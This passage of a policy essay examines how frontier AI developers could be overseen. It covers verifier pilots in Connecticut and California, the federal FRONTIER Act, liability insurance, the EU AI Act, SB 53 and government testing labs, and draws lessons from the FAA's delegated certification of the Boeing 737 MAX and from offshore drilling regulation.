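In spring 2026, Connecticut passed a pilot programme that originally let the state's consumer protection department approve up to five verifiers from July 2027 through June 2030. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) then repealed that provision, but the same act requires the department to run a verification pilot, according to UConn's *2026 Legislative Session Summary* (2026).

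The original terms are more detailed than California's. Under the terms described in the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), each applicant would have to list the risks it intended to check, define an acceptable level for each, and propose ways to measure them. The department would then settle the terms in an agreement with the verifier. This departs from the theory, in which government sets the outcomes. Two verifiers could accept different levels of the same risk, and a developer could prefer the more tolerant one.

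Connecticut limited the legal benefit more tightly. A developer could show its certificate to a court only when a private party sued over an injury or property damage of the kind the verifier had checked for. It could not use the certificate when the attorney general or a state agency sued. The developer would lose the benefit if it had misled the verifier, acted recklessly or ignored a correction the verifier required.

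A verifier would also have to reassess a model after any material change, such as new training data or a new use. The state could withdraw a verifier's approval if, for example, a certified model caused harm that exposed a serious fault in the verifier's methods. The department planned to evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, which may be too early to learn much about rare accidents.

The federal FRONTIER Act goes further than either state law. Its sponsors introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026 with support from both parties (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The largest frontier developers would have to hire licensed IVOs to audit their risk management and report to federal officials. Fathom (2026) supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses early, not only when a catastrophe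 is imminent.

| | California's laws | Connecticut's pilot, as first enacted | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers use a verifier? | No | No | Yes, the largest ones |
| Who defines acceptable risk? | Nobody yet; the state sets criteria for verifiers | Each verifier proposes a definition, and the state agrees terms | Congress requires adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk |
| Who chooses the verifier? | The developer | The developer | The developer |
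| How could a verifier lose its status? | Under procedures the state has yet to write | On grounds set out in the law | The government could revoke its licence |
| Position in early December 2026 | Law, with criteria due in May 2027 | Replaced by a pilot under a later act | Not passed |

In September the bill was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December as part of a larger package. The draft of that package would also have overridden, for three years, state laws on how developers build AI models. It could therefore block California's plan for compulsory checks during training before the checks begin.

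### Competing on leniency

All these schemes let the developer choose its verifier, and Scholl expects verifiers to compete on speed and price. A verifier that exceeded the minimum standard would lose business to one that did not, much as credit-rating agencies lost business when they gave a bank's mortgage securities lower ratings. Hadfield and Clark's market depends on buyers who want good oversight, but a developer racing its competitors mostly wants a certificate.

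Supporters reply that a lenient verifier would lose its licence. The effect of this threat depends on how soon the government acts. Suppose a verifier has five clients, each worth $10 million in future fees, and would lose one of them by reporting a serious fault. The table shows how likely revocation would have to be for reporting the fault to be more profitable, assuming that a verifier that didn't report it would keep all five clients until it lost its licence. As in the earlier examples, each year's fees are worth 0.9 times those of the year before.

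| When the government revokes the licence | Value today of the fees lost | Chance of revocation needed |
|---|---|---|
| At once | $50 million | 20% |
| After one year | $45 million | 22% |
| After ten years | $17 million | 57% |

If the government waits for a disaster before revoking a lenient verifier's licence, it may wait ten years or more, and the verifier's owners could be rich by then. With yearly inspections, it needs to catch only about a fifth of lenient verifiers to deter leniency. A revocable licence without inspections would put AI verifiers in roughly the same position as the audit firm Arthur Andersen in 2000, the year before its client Enron collapsed.

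Governments may also hesitate to close an auditor. Andersen's collapse left only four large accounting firms, and Scholl notes that governments have since avoided destroying another. FTX's accountants, for example, paid a fine of only $745,000. AI would start with fewer qualified verifiers than accounting had auditors. If the law required a certificate and only three verifiers could issue one, closing one verifier could delay every developer it served. Inspectors would need smaller penalties, such as fines, compulsory retraining or a temporary ban on new clients.

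Scholl objects that assigning verifiers at random would destroy the competition that is supposed to produce better tests, but verifiers could compete for the government's approval instead of the developers'. A state that assigned the work could give more of it to verifiers whose findings held up when a second team repeated their tests. Gujarat similarly paid bonuses for accuracy, although repeating a pollution reading is far easier than checking whether a verifier has overlooked a new danger.

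Compulsory audits also have a drawback. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, said that organisations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only to satisfy the law. This happened with Responsible Care's required certificates. For catastrophic risks, minimal compliance is still better than letting the least careful developer opt out.

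### Making an insurer pay for mistakes

AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes replacing paid verifiers with compulsory liability insurance. A verifier that wrongly calls a model safe may lose some future business, but an insurer that makes the same mistake has to pay the victims. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) compares this to compulsory car insurance, which also ensures that victims receive at least some compensation.

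An insurer may care about safety more than its clients do. LawAI gives the example of fire insurance. Making one house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours, which doesn't benefit the owner but does benefit a company that insures the whole street. An insurer that covered several AI developers would similarly benefit when all of them adopted a safeguard that one had discovered.

An insurer has a financial incentive to prevent losses only up to the limit of its policy. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage, and its developer has $20 billion of cover. The insurer's expected loss is $200 million a year, but the public's is $10 billion. The insurer would pay $50 million for an inspection that removed the risk, but not $500 million, even though the public would gain 20 times that amount.

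Trout (2024) proposed a government scheme to address this problem. Developers of models above a certain size would have to pay a fee for each training run, based on independent experts' estimates of the risk, and some of the money would fund safety research. Government could in principle charge for the whole expected harm, which no private insurer would. But Trout recommends tying the fee to the computing power used. Unless the fee also reflected safeguards, careful and careless developers would pay the same for equally large models.

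Private insurers are moving away from AI. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators to let them limit their liability for mistakes by AI systems, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. If no insurer would cover developers, a law requiring them to buy insurance would amount to a ban unless the government provided the cover.

*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the think tank CSIS, explains that insurers are retreating partly because they do not know which models their clients run or whether the safeguards their clients describe exist. It recommends licensed verifiers as part of the remedy, together with a federal backstop for the largest losses. Insurers may therefore be more useful as customers for verification than as a replacement for it, at least for accidents small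 enough to insure.

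## Government regulators and the work they hand back to companies

Private verifiers have only the authority that a government gives them. A government regulator can demand a company's records, fine it or take its product off the market without its consent. But regulators often let companies do much of the checking, because the companies have more staff and know their products better. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing do much of the safety checking on the 737 MAX itself, and two of the aircraft crashed within five months of each other. In AI, developers run most of the tests that new laws require, and government laboratories usually need a developer's permission to test its models.

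### Powers that need no consent

METR had the money and skill to study OpenAI's internal incidents more widely, but OpenAI could refuse it access. Boeing cannot refuse the FAA in the same way, because it may not sell an airliner in the United States until the agency has certified the design. The FAA can also stop airlines from flying an aircraft it has already certified, as it did with the 737 MAX on 13 March 2019. After a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in January 2024, the FAA limited Boeing's production of the aircraft. It also sought $3.1 million in fines for alleged safety violations around that time, according to Fortune (2025).

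The limit on production probably mattered more to Boeing than the fines. In an earlier settlement of 13 enforcement cases and investigations, which took effect in 2016, Boeing paid $12 million and risked another $24 million if it broke the terms. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) points out that the company made more than $80 billion in gross profit from 2010 to 2015, when most of the violations occurred. The $12 million was about 0.015% of that profit.

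Legal powers protect the public only if the regulator is willing to use them. After the first 737 MAX crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the aircraft. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. After the second crash, China, the European Union and Canada grounded the aircraft before the FAA did.

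### Why regulators delegate

Under delegated certification, a regulator lets a company's employees determine, on the regulator's behalf, whether a product complies with the rules. The FAA has relied on manufacturers' employees in this way for more than 50 years. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft.

The FAA could not have quickly replaced the Boeing employees who were authorised to act for it. There were about 1,500 of them, while the FAA office overseeing Boeing had 42 staff, including 23 engineers. As a hypothetical example, if each authorised employee made ten findings a year and each FAA engineer checked one every working day, the engineers could check about a third of the findings and would have no time left for their own certification work.

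Regulators are short of knowledge as well as time. A manufacturer's engineers have worked on a system for years before a regulator sees it, and the company can usually pay them more than a regulator can. The gap is wider in AI. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that private companies own nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and hire nearly 70% of new AI PhDs in their first jobs.

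Delegation can be safe. American airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, when manufacturers were already doing most of the certification work. The hard parts are deciding what to delegate and making sure the people who do the work tell the regulator what they find.

### How Boeing checked its own aircraft

Boeing had to show that the 737 MAX met each of the FAA's requirements. The FAA kept some of the checks for its own engineers and delegated the rest. For each delegated check, a Boeing employee called an authorised representative examined the tests and analyses and decided, on the FAA's behalf, whether the design complied. The FAA was then supposed to review the riskiest delegated work before approving the aircraft.

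The FAA wrote the standard and could end the arrangement, but Boeing chose, paid and supervised the representatives. This was partly a result of changes that the FAA introduced in 2005 and completed in 2009. Previously, the FAA had appointed individual engineers, who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under the new system, Boeing appointed them and its managers handled most communication with the FAA. This saved the agency from answering hundreds of separate enquiries, but the FAA also heard less from the people who knew the aircraft best.

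The FAA meant to delegate only low-risk, well-understood work. In 2013 it gave Boeing 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification tasks, or about a third. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the aircraft, Boeing had 79 of 91, or 87%. The House committee took these figures from a timeline by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2020). The FAA originally kept the safety documents for the flight-control software that contributed to both crashes, but a panel of international aviation authorities found that it later delegated them to Boeing.

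### How the FAA lost track of the software

The software, called MCAS, compensated for the way the 737 MAX's larger engines affected its handling. It could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots, and it relied on only one of the two sensors that measured the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down when the aircraft was flying normally. On the Lion Air flight that crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, it did so more than 20 times. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019 after a similar failure. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board.

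The House committee traced several points at which the FAA could have learned that MCAS was dangerous.

| Date | What happened at Boeing | What the FAA learned |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result "catastrophic" | The committee found no evidence that any of the four authorised representatives who knew of the test told the FAA |
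| June 2013 | Staff planned to describe MCAS as part of an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training; a representative agreed | The committee found no evidence that the representative told the FAA about this reasoning |
| March 2016 | Managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS and, within hours, Boeing asked to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual | The FAA officials who agreed to the removal did not know about the more powerful version |
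| 2016 | A representative asked whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly | Boeing made minor changes, found no breach of the requirements and did not tell the FAA about the concern |

Federal guidelines were based on the assumption that pilots would respond to such a failure within four seconds, so the 2012 test was a clear warning. But no rule required Boeing to share the result. The representatives' job was to decide whether the design complied with the rules, and several seem to have treated everything else as the company's business.

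Information also got lost inside the FAA. Boeing did not submit certification documents on the changes to MCAS, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). Some of the government's flight-test staff knew about the changes, but Courthouse News reported that the engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft did not. If the two groups had talked, the FAA might have recognised the danger even without Boeing's documents.

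The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote its harshly worded report, but other inquiries reached similar conclusions about the FAA's oversight. In 2021 the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. The process itself therefore needed to change.

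### What the inquiries found about pressure

In November 2016, Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives, the employees who act for the FAA, about their independence. Of those who answered, 39% said they had perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. People with a complaint may have been more likely to answer, so these figures could overstate how common the pressure was. The inspector general later concluded that Boeing's arrangements did not ensure that its representatives were independent enough.

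In a survey of the FAA's aviation safety organisation, 56% of respondents in the branch that certifies aircraft thought outside pressure, such as from industry, interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the organisation's staff responded, but the House committee also documented cases in which FAA managers overruled their technical experts and sided with Boeing, including one about lightning protection on the Boeing 787. More government engineers would not have helped in those cases, because the FAA's engineers had already found the problem.

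The pressure may have continued after the crashes. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee reported that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The FAA was using the tests to decide whether the aircraft could fly again. The staff also found that senior FAA leaders may have obstructed the inspector general's review of the crashes.

### The 2020 reform and the return of delegation

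In December 2020, Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA now approves each new authorised representative, who must be able to speak to the agency directly, and managers who interfere with a representative's work can face penalties. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates findings on critical design features. These rules address most of the failures in the table.

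Boeing still employs the representatives. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the law reported that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation by reorganising the unit, but warned that retaliation was still possible, particularly through decisions about pay and layoffs. The inspector general's website lists two of the 14 recommendations from the 2021 report as still open. One is for the FAA to update its rule on adding new technology to existing aircraft models, which is what Boeing did with MCAS.

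The FAA has since let Boeing resume the final check of each finished aircraft. It stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. When the 737 MAX returned to service, FAA staff inspected each newly built aircraft in person. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some aircraft in alternate weeks (FAA, 2025). The FAA found that production quality was comparable whether Boeing or the FAA issued the certificates, and from 20 July 2026 it let Boeing issue them for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft (FAA, 2026).

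Alternating the weeks was a sensible way to compare Boeing's work with the FAA's before giving up control. The result is less reassuring about future designs, because an airworthiness certificate confirms that a finished aircraft is safe to operate, whereas the FAA's failure with MCAS was in approving the design. Boeing also knew that the FAA was watching the comparison and might withhold the authority if it went badly.

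### Offshore drilling before Deepwater Horizon

The US Minerals Management Service regulated the safety of offshore oil wells, leased the seabed to oil companies, and collected the government's share of their revenue. In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and caused an enormous oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The national commission that investigated the disaster found that the agency's interest in revenue had weakened its attention to safety, and that its staff lacked the training and resources to keep up with deep-water drilling.

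This is a clearer case of regulatory capture than the FAA's. In the early 1990s the offshore drilling regulator considered requiring companies to adopt safety-management programmes, but let them follow a voluntary industry standard instead. The programmes became compulsory only after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. The Interior Department's inspector general also found that staff at one of the regulator's offices had accepted gifts from oil companies, such as meals and sports tickets. One inspector examined a company's platforms while negotiating a job with it.

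The commission recommended an independent safety agency, separate from the officials who collected drilling revenue, with a director on a fixed term and funding from industry fees. It also wanted the oil industry to create a self-policing body, modelled on the nuclear industry's INPO, to supplement the government regulator. The Obama administration split up the old agency to separate safety from leasing and revenue, but kept the new safety bureau inside the Interior Department.

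### Who runs the tests under AI laws

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to giving a regulator the kind of power over frontier AI that the FAA has over aviation. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that could pose "systemic risks", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. These developers must reduce the risks, report serious incidents and test their models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. The European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

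A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply with the Act. A developer that signs its safety chapter writes a safety framework, applies it to each new model and sends the Commission a report on the results. It must usually also have the model tested by outside evaluators, whom it chooses. Outside testing is not required if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if no qualified evaluator is available. Meta refused to sign, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

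The Commission can test a model itself if the developer's documents are not enough to establish compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. These powers are an important safeguard against the kind of omission that misled the FAA, but the Commission has to suspect that something is missing before it will use them.

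California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on the developer. The largest frontier developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report what their tests found when they release a new model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The state does no testing of its own. It can fine a developer that breaks its own framework, but the developer may weaken the framework if it publishes the change and the reasons for it within 30 days. The law would therefore not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its commitment to pause.

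SB 53 also protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It does not cover reports to outside evaluators, so it may not help an employee in the position of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed.

New York's RAISE Act is similar but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. It shortens the deadline for reporting most incidents to 72 hours and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

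| | Tests by the developer | Tests by the state | Powers in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Required for models with systemic risk | Possible, with or without the developer's consent | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher; can restrict or recall a model |
| California's SB 53 | Those in the developer's own framework | None | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
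| New York's RAISE Act | Those in the developer's own framework | None | None until January 2027, then fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Not its role | By agreement, mainly on national security | None over developers |
| UK AI Security Institute | Not its role | By agreement, mainly on serious misuse and loss of control | None over developers |

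For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the highest European fine would be $600 million, while the highest Californian fine for a single violation would be $1 million. Bad publicity and lawsuits may worry such a company more than California's fine.

All three laws leave developers to do most of the testing, as the FAA did with Boeing. A developer's testers are in some ways even less independent than Boeing's representatives, who were formally supposed to act for the government. Someone testing a frontier model under SB 53 works only for the developer.

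### Government laboratories that need an invitation

The United States and Britain both have government teams that test frontier models. The American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. By May 2026 it had voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Hatheway accepts that CAISI's security tests may be rigorous but does not consider it independent of the industry. CAISI depends on developers for access and describes itself as their "primary point of contact" in government. It also concentrates on threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so other risks get less attention.

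Britain's AI Security Institute also depends on developers for access. It could not properly test the final safeguards on GPT-5.5, and it had no legal power to delay the release until it could. Government evaluators may be more independent than private ones in who pays and appoints them, but that does not give them more control over access or over what happens after a bad finding.

In May 2026 the White House was considering an executive order on examining new models before release. One option would have put the National Security Agency, the national cyber director and the director of national intelligence in charge, without necessarily letting them block a model. The order that President Trump issued in June made the examinations voluntary, so a developer can decline. Earlier access gives officials more time to prepare for a dangerous model, for instance by fixing weaknesses in government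 computers that it could exploit.

Developers may agree anyway because they fear what else the government could do. In a September essay, the policy writer Anton Leicht argued that AI companies had been too cautious to find out what would happen if they refused a White House request. Anthropic and OpenAI did not want a legal fight before listing their shares, and Meta and xAI valued their relationship with the administration. This informal pressure can be quick and effective, but it is a poor substitute for a legal power because it depends on who is in office and companies cannot easily appeal against it.

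### Dividing the work

A regulator can keep control without running every test itself. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, makes drug companies pay for and run their own clinical trials, but it sets requirements for the trials, can inspect the sites, reviews the data and can refuse to approve the drug. Delegation would have been much safer if Boeing had been required to give the FAA every simulator result on MCAS, including the unfavorable ones.

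In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) studied nine auditing systems in high-risk industries to work out how governments might divide AI audits between public and private bodies. They split an audit into designing the tests, collecting the evidence and judging it. Public bodies tended to do more of this work when an industry could seriously harm outsiders, its risks were uncertain, its information was sensitive and its claims were expensive to check. In aviation, public bodies were heavily involved in all three steps. For radio devices, private auditors collected and judged the security evidence, and the government mainly assessed the auditors.

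Applying this pattern to AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. Under public supervision, private auditors could examine a company's management and security and test models from the outside. This division is sensible because a government can protect secrets that developers would hesitate to show a private firm, and private auditors have experience checking management and security in other industries.

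The study describes how governments divide audits but does not measure which divisions work. Stein and colleagues assume that oversight is effective when the auditor's characteristics suit the industry's risks. This assumption needs testing because aviation ranks high for public involvement, yet Boeing's employees did most of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Likewise, if a law put a public body in charge of testing AI but the body had too few staff, developers could still end up doing most of the work.

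### Dangers of testing by the state

A public body would need many people to do this well. Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff, as in nuclear safety. Suppose five developers each release four models a year and each review takes three months. The government would then be running five reviews at a time. With 20 people on each, it would need 100 testers, plus staff to inspect companies and investigate incidents. A government could afford 100 testers, but that number would be a large share of the people who already do this work full-time.

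A three-month review of a new model could delay useful products, and the developer might already be using a more capable model internally by the time the review ended. A shorter review might miss dangers. A regulator could ease this tradeoff by starting its review during training and concentrating on what had changed since the last model, but it would then need continuous access to the company.

Political pressure can make a regulator more lenient or more severe. In June 2026 the FAA proposed changes to speed up the certification of new airliners and bring its rules closer to Europe's (Shepardson, 2026, *FAA proposes to speed new commercial aircraft certifications*). In October the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, called for faster approvals, citing long delays and foreign competition (Ryan, 2026, *Duffy Calls for Faster Aircraft Certification*). Removing duplicated work need not make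 aircraft less safe, but competition from Airbus was one of the pressures behind the 737 MAX. AI regulators will also be urged to move faster because of competition from China. An administration could also use safety reviews to punish a developer it disliked, which would be hard to detect if the results were secret.

Some secrecy is unavoidable, but if intelligence agencies run the tests, the public may not even learn whether a model passed. Outsiders could establish what went wrong with the 737 MAX because Congress obtained about 600,000 pages of records and published much of what it found. An AI regulator could publish its methods, its overall conclusion and any disagreement with the developer, and give the classified details to a legislative committee.

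Leicht would avoid some of these problems by having the government secure access for private evaluators such as METR, who would work inside the developers and investigate incidents. The evaluators already have the expertise, and developers' staff are more likely to talk to them than to the NSA. Their skills would remain useful whichever agency ended up in charge of AI. CAISI, by contrast, has talented staff but seems unlikely to have the administration's full trust.

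The evaluators could be more critical if developers could no longer send them away, but they could still become too friendly with the people they worked beside. Leicht accepts that the government would need some experts to supervise them, though fewer than it would need to supervise the developers directly. The FAA's 42 staff had a similar job, supervising the people who checked the aircraft, and there were too few of them to do it well.
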